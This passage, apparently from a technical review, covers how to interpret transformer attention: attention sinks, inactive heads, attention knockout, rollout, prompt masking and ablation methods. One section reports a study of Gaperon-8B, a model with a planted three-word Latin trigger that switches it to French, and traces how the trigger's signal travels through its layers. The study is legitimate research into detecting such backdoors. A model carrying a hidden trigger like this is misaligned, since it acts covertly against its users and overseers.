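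Among ordinary words, common ones also had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between vector length and rarity was 0.75, while attention weights were almost unrelated to rarity (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the contribution of words like "the" mainly by shortening their transformed vectors, which a map of the attention weights doesn't show.

The measure is better at ruling out an effect than at establishing one. In the earlier example, a position's direct contribution to the choice between "are" and "is" can't exceed $c_{ij}$ times the length of the difference between the two unembedding vectors, so a position with a tiny $c_{ij}$ has a tiny direct effect on the verb. A large $c_{ij}$ doesn't guarantee a large direct effect, because the position's vector may point in a direction irrelevant to the verb.

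### Removing a sink

Even a position with a tiny contribution can matter, because its weight is unavailable to the other positions. Suppose a head divides its attention between a sink and one content word:

| | Weight | Value length | Contribution | Weight with sink masked | Contribution with sink masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Content word | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 4.0 |

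Setting the sink's value vector to zero removes only 0.019 from the head's output. Masking the sink shifts its attention weight to the content word, whose contribution rises twentyfold, from 0.20 to 4.0. Masking can therefore change the model's answer because the sink no longer keeps the head's output small, so a changed answer doesn't show that the model used information from the sink's position.

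Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, express this as a formula. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

$$o_i \approx (1 - a_{i,\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} \tilde{a}_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j, \qquad \tilde{a}_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{i,\text{sink}}}$$

The weights $\tilde{a}_{ij}$ are those the head would have without the sink. The factor in front scales the head's output and is 0.05 in the example.

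In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested both interventions on a small transformer with one head. The head had to add nothing at positions where the correct output was the unchanged input, and had to cancel the input at others. After training, it gave the first token 99.3% of its attention where it had to add nothing and 1.2% where it had to cancel the input. After multiplication by the output matrix, the first token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens.

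| Intervention | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0187 |
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | 0.0187 |
| Remove the sink and rescale the other weights | 0.1439 |
| Give the sink an ordinary value vector | 0.5001 |

The model relied on having the sink available, although the sink's value vector made no difference. The last row also shows that attention to the first token could transmit a large signal but normally didn't, because there was almost nothing to transmit.

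Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero in two much larger language models. When they did this only in heads that gave the first token more than 0.75 of their attention on average, the average score on nine benchmarks barely changed, from 70.36 to 70.38 in Qwen3-8B and from 66.91 to 67.09 in Qwen3-14B. This is good evidence that those heads take nothing important from the first token.

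The result was different when Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value vector in every head. The average score fell to 65.90 in Qwen3-14B and 64.10 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-8B, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped from 75.42 to 50.27. They call the loss negligible, which doesn't fit a drop of 25 points. Apparently, heads that attend less strongly to the first token do use its value vector, so the token isn't an empty sink throughout the model.

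Some strong sinks have short value vectors and others have value vectors of normal length, but the two kinds look alike on an attention map. Fesser and colleagues found both in DINOv2-G, a transformer that processes images as sequences of patches. In its early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position, which they call broadcasting.

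In pretrained image models, zeroing the value vector of a near-empty sink changed the final representations very little, while zeroing that of a broadcasting sink changed them substantially. Replacing a broadcasting sink's value vector with the one from a different image had a much smaller effect than zeroing it, so the heads attending to these sinks seem to add nearly the same vector for every image. A model can therefore rely on a head's output without relying on any information about the input that the head attends to.

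### Different weights, same output

A head can sometimes produce the same output from quite different attention weights. Suppose each value vector is a single number and three positions have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 2, and so do the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The entries of the difference between them, (0.2, −0.4, 0.2), sum to zero, so the total weight is still 1. Their products with the values also sum to zero, so the output doesn't change. Someone who knew only the values and the output couldn't tell which weights the head had used.

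Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different attention weights can give the same output whenever a text is long enough. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the transformed value vectors, one for each of $d_s$ positions. Its rank is at most $d_v$, the length of a head's value vectors, because every row has passed through a space with only $d_v$ dimensions. A change $\tilde{a}$ to the weights leaves the output unchanged if $\tilde{a}T = 0$. These changes form the left null space of $T$, which has at least $d_s - d_v$ dimensions.

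The new weights must also sum to 1, which removes one dimension, and none may be negative. Since a softmax gives every position a weight above zero, a small enough change keeps them all positive. So alternative weights exist whenever $d_s$ exceeds $d_v + 1$. BERT's heads have $d_v = 64$, so for a text of 128 tokens, a head's weights could change in at least 63 independent directions without altering its output.

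To remove this ambiguity, Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that lies in the null space and call the remainder effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which still gives an output of 2. In BERT, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens and became less correlated with it as texts grew longer. Ordinary attention to the separator peaked in the middle layers, but effective attention showed no such peak. This agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding, by a different method, that the separator contributes little.

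Effective attention has drawbacks as an explanation. Its weights needn't sum to 1, as the example shows, and some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) raises this objection and proposes another projection, called efficient attention, whose weights remain a probability distribution. The head may also have been unable to produce the alternative weights, an issue that was part of the 2019 dispute over text classifiers. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts only alternatives that the head's own queries and keys could generate.

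Effective attention also describes only the output the head produced. A sink whose value vector is zero has zero effective attention, because changing its weight while the other weights stay fixed doesn't change the output. Masking that sink changes the other weights, which in the earlier example multiplied the content word's contribution by 20.

### When softmax attention requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that sinks are unavoidable for one kind of task, so a better training method could not remove them there. Each input starts with a fixed marker, followed by tokens with random content, one of which is a trigger. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the marker, at the trigger and zero at every other position.

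The theorem concerns a single layer with one softmax head. It says that if the model's worst-case error is small enough, the head must give the opening marker nearly all its attention at every position except the trigger, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof supposes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose the head gives a substantial weight to an ordinary token at a position where the output should be zero. The matrix $W_O W_V$ must then shrink that token almost to nothing. Cancellation between tokens can't do the job, because the model must also be correct on short inputs with too few tokens to cancel.
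2. Since the content is random, this must hold for a whole range of tokens, including pairs that differ clearly in one part of their content.
3. At the trigger, the same matrix has to pass on that content so that the head can compute the average. If it shrinks both tokens of a pair almost to nothing, the output can't reflect the difference between them, and the error can't be small.

This conflict doesn't arise for the opening marker, because its content never enters the average. The head can put all its attention on the marker and map the marker to zero without losing any information it would use later.

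ReLU attention avoids this problem because all its weights can be zero at once. It replaces the softmax with the positive part of each score, divided by the number of earlier positions. Ran-Milo constructed a ReLU head that solves the task perfectly and never attends to the marker from positions other than the trigger. In experiments with inputs of 16 tokens, trained softmax models developed strong sinks, while ReLU models reached comparable accuracy without them. Guo and colleagues had also found that ReLU attention learned their copying task without a sink.

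For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position other than the trigger. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head gave the marker almost no attention while others had strong sinks. The proof also covers only tasks of this form. It helps explain sinks in heads that act on a particular cue and otherwise add almost nothing, but it can't establish that a given sink in a large language model is necessary.

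Some recent language models give their heads another way to add almost nothing. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, so the weights on the actual tokens can sum to less than 1. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a separate gate. Fu and colleagues found no first-token sink in either model, but report that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which also has such a learned term. In Qwen3-Next, the attention weights still sum to 1 when the gate is almost closed, so a head can attend strongly to a meaningful word and add almost nothing.

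### Finding inactive heads

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested how many heads a model can do without on a given input, and which measurements find them. They compared six scores:

| Score | Sign of a possibly inactive head |
|---|---|
| Average attention weight on the first token | High |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | Low, meaning attention falls on few tokens |
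| Length of the first token's value vector | Low |
| Average length of all value vectors | Low |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | Low |
| Average length of the head's output | Low |

Dividing each score by its average over the heads in the same layer gave six more scores, which can be compared across layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, a value vector of length 1.0 could be among the longest in the first layer and among the shortest in the last.

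The study covered 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. While a model answered MMLU questions, the experiment scored every head on every input and set the outputs of those beyond a threshold to zero. Different heads could therefore drop out on different questions. Varying the threshold showed how many heads could go before accuracy fell by more than 1%. A selection of the results gives the percentage of heads:

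| Model | Found by first-token weight | Found by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B-DPO | 2.1 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6 | 12.2 |

The average length of a head's output, relative to its layer, was the best score for eight of the 14 models and among the top three for 13. First-token weight was best for three. The scores also selected quite different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, when each score selected about 10% of heads, first-token weight selected fewer than a fifth of the heads selected by the other kinds of score.

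First-token weight did worst on the OLMo-2 models. To select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold at only 0.077, which means that most heads gave the first token very little attention and few were real sinks. The threshold also varied with the test, rising to 0.265 on questions about everyday physical tasks, while the threshold for relative output length stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 on all three tests they compared. A head can add little because it attends to several tokens with small value vectors, and first-token weight doesn't detect this.

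The comparison somewhat favours the new scores. The 12.2% average uses whichever of the 11 other scores did best on each model, judged on the same benchmark, so anyone who had to choose one score in advance would probably find fewer heads. The output matrix can also stretch or shrink the heads' outputs after their lengths are measured. MMLU only requires choosing one answer from a short list, so a head that makes no difference there may still matter when the model writes an essay or a program.

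Zeroing the selected heads together is a demanding test because it can also reveal heads that serve as backups for each other. Accuracy eventually fell as the threshold rose to include heads with larger outputs.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, viewed first-token weight more favourably. They removed one head at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy on MMLU. Removing a head with a high first-token weight consistently made almost no difference. Removing a head with a low weight had more varied effects and sometimes reduced accuracy, most noticeably in Gemma-3-4B, which has 272 heads compared with more than 1,000 in each of the others.

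These results are mostly compatible with the larger study. A strong sink is a fairly good sign that a head is dispensable, but many dispensable heads have no strong sink. Sok and colleagues also found low first-token weights in the early layers of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, where removing a head still had little effect. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, however, some heads had elevated first-token weights, and removing them occasionally reduced accuracy.

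Removing several heads together may do harm even if removing any one of them does not. Sok and colleagues also permanently deleted the heads with the highest first-token weight. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, the average accuracy of Gemma-3-4B on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 0.648 to 0.641. At 25%, the average for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.673 to 0.631, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.524. The average did not reflect much of the damage to Llama's ordinary text prediction. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 7.71 to 20.55.

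### Heads that are inactive only on some inputs

In Llama 2-7B, Guo and colleagues found a head (layer 16, head 25, counting both from zero) that is inactive on Wikipedia articles and active on computer code from GitHub. On Wikipedia text, it attends almost entirely to the first token, and setting its output to zero leaves the model's prediction loss unchanged. On code, it attends to many tokens, and removing it makes the predictions worse. Someone who tested it only on Wikipedia would have classed it as useless.

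The trigger tasks reproduce this pattern on a small scale, and it can also occur within a single text. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B, a Google model, that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the opening marker. The head's average attention to that marker over a page of prose would be high, and removing the head might not change the score on a test where apostrophes rarely matter. Neither result would show that the model can do without the head after an apostrophe.

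It is less clear how many heads switch in this way. Fu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters and found that attention to tokens other than the sink was concentrated in the same small group of heads on every dataset they compared. They take this as a sign that most heads remain underused whatever the input. But their measure averages over all the tokens in a dataset, so a head active on one token in a hundred would look almost the same as one that is never active.

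## Blocking attention to parts of the prompt, layer by layer

Removing a head can show that the answer depends on it, but not which part of the prompt the head took its information from. To find out, researchers leave the heads in place and stop chosen positions from attending to certain others. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*.

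### Attention knockout step by step

1. Choose the links to block and the layers to block them in. In "The keys to the cabinet", one might stop "cabinet" from attending to "keys" in layers 10 to 14.
2. In those layers, add minus infinity to the attention score of each blocked link before the softmax, in every head.
3. Let the model compute everything else as usual.
4. Compare the answer with that of an ordinary run, for example by the logit difference between "are" and "is".

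Dangal and Shakya changed the scores in the same way to raise attention to function words, but used a small positive number instead of minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a blocked link has zero weight, and the softmax redistributes its former weight among the other positions. In the invented example from the first section, blocking the link to "keys" would change the head's contribution from +0.46 to −0.16, which favours "is".

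Geva and colleagues used the method to study how models complete facts such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They tested the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J on about 1,200 statements that each model completed correctly. They blocked the final position from attending either to the subject's name or to the other words, in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. Blocking the name in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The final position therefore seems to receive information about the relation ("is owned by") first and the subject afterwards.

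A knockout can show that something important passes along a link, but not what it is. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), which applies the method to a family of models that move information between positions without ordinary attention, acknowledges this limit. It also warns that the method can miss information spread over many links, and that blocking puts the model in an unnatural state, so the disruption itself may cause part of the change.

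### What a late layer finds at a position

By the time the final position attends to a subject's name, the vector at the end of the name holds much more than the name. Geva and colleagues took the vector at the end of "Iron Man" from layer 40 of GPT-2 and converted it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens for a subject appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Most of this information came from the feed-forward networks in the early layers, so the model had added knowledge that was not in the prompt.

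A word's vector may also hold information from other words. For example, an early head may have already copied the information that "keys" is plural into the vector for "cabinet". Blocking attention to "keys" in a late layer may then change nothing, even though the model's choice of verb depends on that word.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how quickly attention weights lose their connection to the input words across layers. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. The model gave its answer at a special token that could attend to the whole input. To measure each word's importance, they replaced it with an "unknown word" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The special token's attention weights had an average rank correlation with these importance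 scores of 0.69 in the first layer but only 0.10 in the second.

### Attention rollout

To correct for this mixing, Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back through the layers to the input. They averaged the weights over all heads in a layer to get a matrix $W^{(\ell)}$, where each row shows how one position divides its attention. Since the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward, they gave half of the total to attention and half to the position itself:

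$$\bar{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,W^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R^{(\ell)} = \bar{A}^{(\ell)} R^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and each row of $R^{(\ell)}$ estimates how much each input word has contributed to one position after layer $\ell$. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that the estimate equals the product of the weights along each path from the word to the position, added up over all paths.

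Suppose a text has only two positions, "keys" and "cabinet". In the first layer, "cabinet" gives 0.8 of its attention to "keys" and 0.2 to itself. In the second, it gives 0.1 to "keys" and 0.9 to itself. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which reduces the weights from "cabinet" to "keys" to 0.4 and 0.05. It then adds the direct path in the second layer, 0.05, to the path through "cabinet", 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. This gives "keys" a share of 0.43, whereas a map of the second layer's attention shows 0.1.

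Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow from a word to a position. Both methods agreed much better than the raw weights with the importance scores in the later layers:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
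| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The main weakness of rollout is that it treats an attention weight as the share of information transferred. If the first layer copied almost nothing from "keys" because the value vector there was tiny, rollout would still give "keys" a share of 0.43. Rollout also ignores the feed-forward networks and assumes, without measuring it, an equal split between attention and the residual stream. The improvement was smaller in a larger pretrained model. In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, trained to classify film reviews, the last-layer correlation with gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention, and never tested them on data where the important words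 had been identified independently of the model.

In models that generate text, rollout also favours early words, as Abnar and Zuidema warned. The first token can attend only to itself, so it keeps any share it gains. If the first layer of the example were repeated ten times, "cabinet" would keep less than 1% of its own share, and "keys" would have the rest. An attention sink on the first token increases this bias.

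### Masking the instructions and examples from a given layer onwards

One can block attention to part of the prompt at a given layer and see whether the model can still do its task, rather than estimating where information went. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) did this for translation. They later added newer models and programming tasks in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, presented at NeurIPS 2024. They found that language models keep attending to instructions and examples they no longer need.

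A typical prompt contained an instruction such as "Translate English to French", five example translations and a new sentence to translate. The neutral labels "Q:" and "A:" separated the parts without giving away the task. The mask blocked attention to the examples, and in some versions also to the instruction, from a chosen layer $\ell$ to the last layer. Earlier layers worked normally. Sia and colleagues moved $\ell$ from the first layer to the last and, for each position, used the BLEU score to measure how closely the translations matched reference translations.

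If the model can still translate when the mask starts at layer 16, then whatever it needs from the masked text has already reached other positions, such as those of the new sentence. As the mask moved up, the results fell into three phases:

1. With the mask starting in the early layers, BLEU was close to zero, and moving it up made little difference.
2. Around the middle layers, moving it up by a few layers raised BLEU steeply, by more than 20 points.
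3. After that, BLEU levelled off near its unmasked value, and further access to the masked text brought little or no benefit.

Sia and colleagues call the start of the plateau the task-recognition point. All the models have 30 or 32 layers, but the plateau began at different depths:

| Model | Task | Start of plateau (layer) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Translation | about 25 |
| BLOOM 3B | Translation | 15–20 |
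| LLaMA 7B | English to French | about 18 |
| LLaMA 7B | French to English | about 14 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | English to French | about 16 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | French to English | about 13 |
| StarCoder2-3B | Writing Python programs | about 19 |
| StarCoder2-7B | Writing Python programs | 20–23 |

These layer numbers are approximate because they were read from curves. For Llama 3.1-8B, the NeurIPS version puts the English-to-French plateau at layer 16 but elsewhere says the model is very close to its best score at layer 14, so a difference of one or two layers means little. The gap between the two translation directions is more convincing because it appears in both generations of Llama and in their instruction-tuned versions. Sia and colleagues attribute the earlier plateau for translation into English to the dominance of English in the training data, but they did not test this explanation separately.

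In GPT-Neo and BLOOM, the plateau began at nearly the same layer regardless of the number of examples. Instruction tuning did not change where it began in the Llama models, although the tuned models translated better when masking started at an early layer and they could still attend to the instruction.

### Masking the source sentence too

The plateau might also occur because the late layers don't need to attend to any part of the prompt, in which case the result would not be specific to instructions and examples. To test this, Sia and colleagues also masked the sentence to be translated, leaving only the text the model had already generated. In the first version of the study, GPT-Neo and LLaMA never regained their normal performance under this mask. All the models needed access to the full prompt until much later layers than they needed access to the instructions and examples.

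In the NeurIPS version, masking only the source sentence also gave a later and slower recovery, which often levelled off just a few layers before the end. The Llama models reached a point where they no longer needed the source sentence, but this effect was much weaker in the other models. The late layers therefore still use the prompt, but mainly the source sentence.

A training experiment by Sia and colleagues gave some independent support. They added a small trainable adapter to one layer of Llama 3.1-8B at a time and trained it on 400 or 800 translation pairs without instructions. Adapters worked best in layers before the plateau. For French to English with 400 pairs, the successful adapters were mostly in layers 10 to 15. For English to French, 400 pairs were too few for an adapter to succeed at any layer.

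If a model doesn't need the examples after layer $r$ of $n$, it can stop processing them there. With $k$ examples about as long as the new sentence, this saves roughly

$$\frac{n - r}{n} \times \frac{k}{k+1}$$

of the computation on the prompt. For $n = 32$, $r = 14$ and $k = 5$, the saving is about 47%. The heads themselves were mostly not dispensable. When Sia and colleagues trained a switch for each head in GPT-Neo and BLOOM, only about 10% of the heads switched off.

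### Later evidence on attention that is no longer needed

The masking experiments show that late attention to the examples is unnecessary, but Sia and colleagues did not report how much the late layers normally attend to the examples. No direct replication seems to have appeared, but *Progressive Cramming* (2026) measured both attention and reliance in a similar setting. It compresses a text into learned input vectors from which a model can reconstruct the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B, the late layers attended most to the compressed input, yet blocking this attention had a negligible effect on the reconstruction. Blocking attention to the compressed input in the early layers made the reconstruction much worse.

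Part of that late attention may be a sink, because the study measured attention to the first position. Blocking attention in the early layers ruined the reconstruction but did not lower the model's accuracy on other tasks with the compressed text in its input.

The term "task recognition" can also mislead, because *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses it differently, for how strongly a layer's vectors favour the possible labels of a classification task over unrelated words. By that measure, recognition appeared only in the deeper layers, after the model had begun to favour the correct label over the incorrect ones. The two results don't contradict each other, because that study measured what the vectors contain, while Sia and colleagues measured when the model can lose access to the examples. The plateau is best understood as the layer after which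 the model can do without the masked text.

Sia and colleagues expect their findings to extend to other tasks. They chose translation and programming because a model is unlikely to learn either from five examples, so the examples mainly tell it which task to perform. When the examples contain a new rule, the model may need to attend to them through more layers. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, trained small models on puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids define a transformation. They then blocked the final position from attending to the example grids, five layers at a time. In Qwen3-1.7B, blocking the early layers made the correct answer more probable, while blocking layers after about the thirteenth made it less probable. This result comes from a single selected prompt, and they present it as exploratory.

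### Information copied before the block

Blocking attention to an input only in the late layers can make a model appear to ignore that input even when it determines the answer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers had planted a trigger during training. The trigger is three Latin words, nine tokens long, that make the model switch from English to French. Kulumba and colleagues measured the switch as the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. The median difference was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

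They then set the stored key and value vectors at the trigger's positions to zero. This differs slightly from a standard knockout because the positions can still receive attention but pass on no content. When they blocked the trigger this way only in the late layers, the model still switched to French. As they extended the block back towards layer 17, the French signal gradually weakened. When the block started at layer 0, the French signal disappeared, however few further layers the block covered.

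The late block failed because earlier layers had already copied the trigger's information to the final position. In a separate test, Kulumba and colleagues ran the model with a corrupted trigger and restored the normal activation at the final position, one layer at a time. This had little effect in the first layers but became effective between layers 3 and 7. The two tests don't fully agree on when copying ends, because blocking attention still had some effect at layer 17. Further experiments on that layer did not establish what its attention contributes.

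### Relay tokens

Even a block in every layer can let information from the blocked text reach the final position if it covers only that position. Other tokens may already have attended to the blocked text, and the final position can still attend to them. Dangal and Shakya proposed that function words relay information this way, as described earlier, but other tokens can too.

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, discuss this problem in a study of models that answer questions about images. Qwen3-VL-8B answers more accurately when the question comes after the image than when it comes before. To find out why, they blocked the position that produces the answer from attending to either the question or the image, in all 36 layers. The table gives the change in accuracy on 250 yes-or-no items:

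| Blocked text or image | Question before image | Question after image |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| Image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random text of the same length as the question | +0.004 | −0.008 |

When the question came after the image, blocking the answer's direct attention to the question lowered accuracy from 0.588 to 0.532. If guessing scores about 0.5, the model lost nearly two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The tokens between the question and the answer, such as punctuation and the instruction to answer yes or no, could still attend to the question and pass its content on. The knockout therefore measured only what the direct link added.

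The zero for the image should be read with the same caution. When the question comes after the image, its tokens can attend to the image and pass information from it to the answer position. The result shows that the answer position didn't need to attend to the image directly, but the model may still have used the image.

Researchers can close these indirect routes by blocking the input from more positions. *Back to the Question* (2026) studies how irrelevant images mislead a model. One of its knockouts blocks those images from every position after the last image, including the question and the answer-format instructions. Sia and colleagues likewise blocked the examples from all later positions, so a relay could pass on only what it had collected before layer $\ell$. But a broader block disrupts more of the model. Abhinandan and colleagues also tried a broader block that cut off the relay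 tokens, but its results were less clear, and they use it only as supporting evidence.

### Redundancy across layers

A model may also take the same information from a position in several layers. Blocking attention to that position in one layer then has little effect, because the model still gets the information in the others. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which applies knockouts to models that control robots, blocks windows of neighbouring layers because the residual stream carries information past a single blocked layer.

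The results for GPT-Neo suggest this kind of redundancy. When Sia and colleagues switched off all attention in a single layer, translation stayed close to normal if that layer was about the fifteenth or later. But the plateau began only around layer 25, so masking the examples in every layer from the fifteenth onwards still made translation worse. The model apparently relied on attention to the examples somewhere in those layers, but not in any particular one.

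Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, compared single layers and windows directly. They studied Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between answer options, each with a name and a description. A marker token in front of each option collects the information for its score. Khan and colleagues moved the names to the wrong descriptions, so that the correct name and the correct description pointed to different options. A version of Laya that they had trained further followed the name on 66.9% of 320 questions. They then blocked each marker from attending to its own option's name:

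| Layers blocked | Questions on which the model followed the name |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 16 only (the most effective single layer) | 25.7% |
| 14 to 17 | 16.2% |
| 16 to 19 | 15.0% |
| All 28 | 3.8% |

Blocking layer 13, 17 or 20 alone also had an effect of at least five percentage points. Blocking even the best four-layer window understated the model's reliance on the names, since blocking all layers lowered the rate much further. Blocking the markers from the question or the text it concerned made almost no difference, so the effect was specific to the names.

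Attention weights only partly showed which layers mattered. The markers attended to the names most in layers 5, 6, 13, 16, 17 and 20, but blocking that attention in windows that ended before layer 14 had much less effect. Across 13 four-layer windows, attention to the names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking it. Khan and colleagues call the correlation only suggestive, because the windows overlap.

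The inputs can be redundant too. When the names stood next to their correct descriptions, the model answered 90.3% of the questions correctly. Blocking the markers from attending to the names in every layer left accuracy at 90.6%, and blocking them from attending to the descriptions left it at 88.4%. The model could use either source in place of the other, so these small changes don't show that it hardly relied on the blocked text. Its strong preference for names became visible only when the names and descriptions conflicted.

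## Removing or replacing the output of single heads

Attention knockout usually blocks a link in every head of a layer at once, so it doesn't show which head carried the information. To find the head, researchers leave all the links open and overwrite one head's output. How much the answer changes depends partly on what replaces the original output.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers use three main replacements:

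| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Later layers treat zeros as the absence of information |
| Mean | The head's average output over a dataset | The average contains nothing specific to this input, and later layers can process it normally |
| Resample | The head's output on another input | The two inputs differ only in the property of interest |

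Zero ablation removes everything the head adds, including any part that is the same for every input. Later layers may have adapted to that constant part during training, so removing it can harm performance even if the head carries no information about the current text, as with the broadcasting sinks in image models. Mean ablation keeps the constant part, but the average of a head's outputs on singular and plural sentences may be a vector the head never produces.

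Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the one it produces on another input, so it tests only the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend it because it is precise in this way and tends to put the model in a less unnatural state. But like the swap of "keys" for "doors", it misses heads that handle only what the two inputs share.

Some researchers prefer zero ablation, the harsher test. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which examines heads in reasoning models, uses it because mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. Zeroing shows how benchmark scores change when the heads are completely off, but some of the damage may come from losing the constant part of their output rather than information about the problem.

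Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. Suppose a direction inside the model has the activation $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on a partner prompt with the opposite answer. Replacing $a$ with a value $v$ then amounts to the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

The dose is +1 if nothing changes, −1 if $v$ is the partner's value, and 0 at the midpoint, which favours neither answer. With invented activations of 5 on "The keys to the cabinet" and 1 on "The key to the cabinet", the doses are:

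| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 |
| Resampled from another plural sentence | 4 | +0.5 |
| Mean over a dataset | 2 | −0.5 |
| Resampled from the singular partner | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 |

Here zero ablation pushes the model further towards "is" than a real singular sentence would. With other activations, it might hardly push the model at all. If we zero two heads and compare the damage, we may therefore be comparing a large change to one head's output with a small change to the other's. Researchers with paired prompts can avoid this by choosing the size of the change themselves.

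### Activation patching with clean and corrupted prompts

Activation patching also uses paired prompts. The test of sufficiency compares the logit difference in three runs. The clean run uses "The keys to the cabinet", the corrupted run uses "The key to the cabinet", and the patched run uses the corrupted prompt with one head's output copied from the clean run.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a share of the gap between the first two runs, which researchers often call recovery:

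$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The recovery is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, so patching this one head closes 60% of the gap, which is enough to change the model's answer from "is" to "are". A recovery of 0 means that the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and a recovery of 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. A negative recovery means that the patch pushed the answer the wrong way. The recoveries of different heads needn't sum to 1, because two heads that carry the same information may each close most of the gap.

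The choice of corruption affects which heads the method finds. Zhang and Nanda showed this with indirect object identification, in which the model must complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The task is a standard test case because earlier research had already traced it to particular heads in the smallest GPT-2 model. Three of these heads, the name movers, attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy the name. Four others, the S-inhibition heads, make the name movers attend less to the repeated name, "John".

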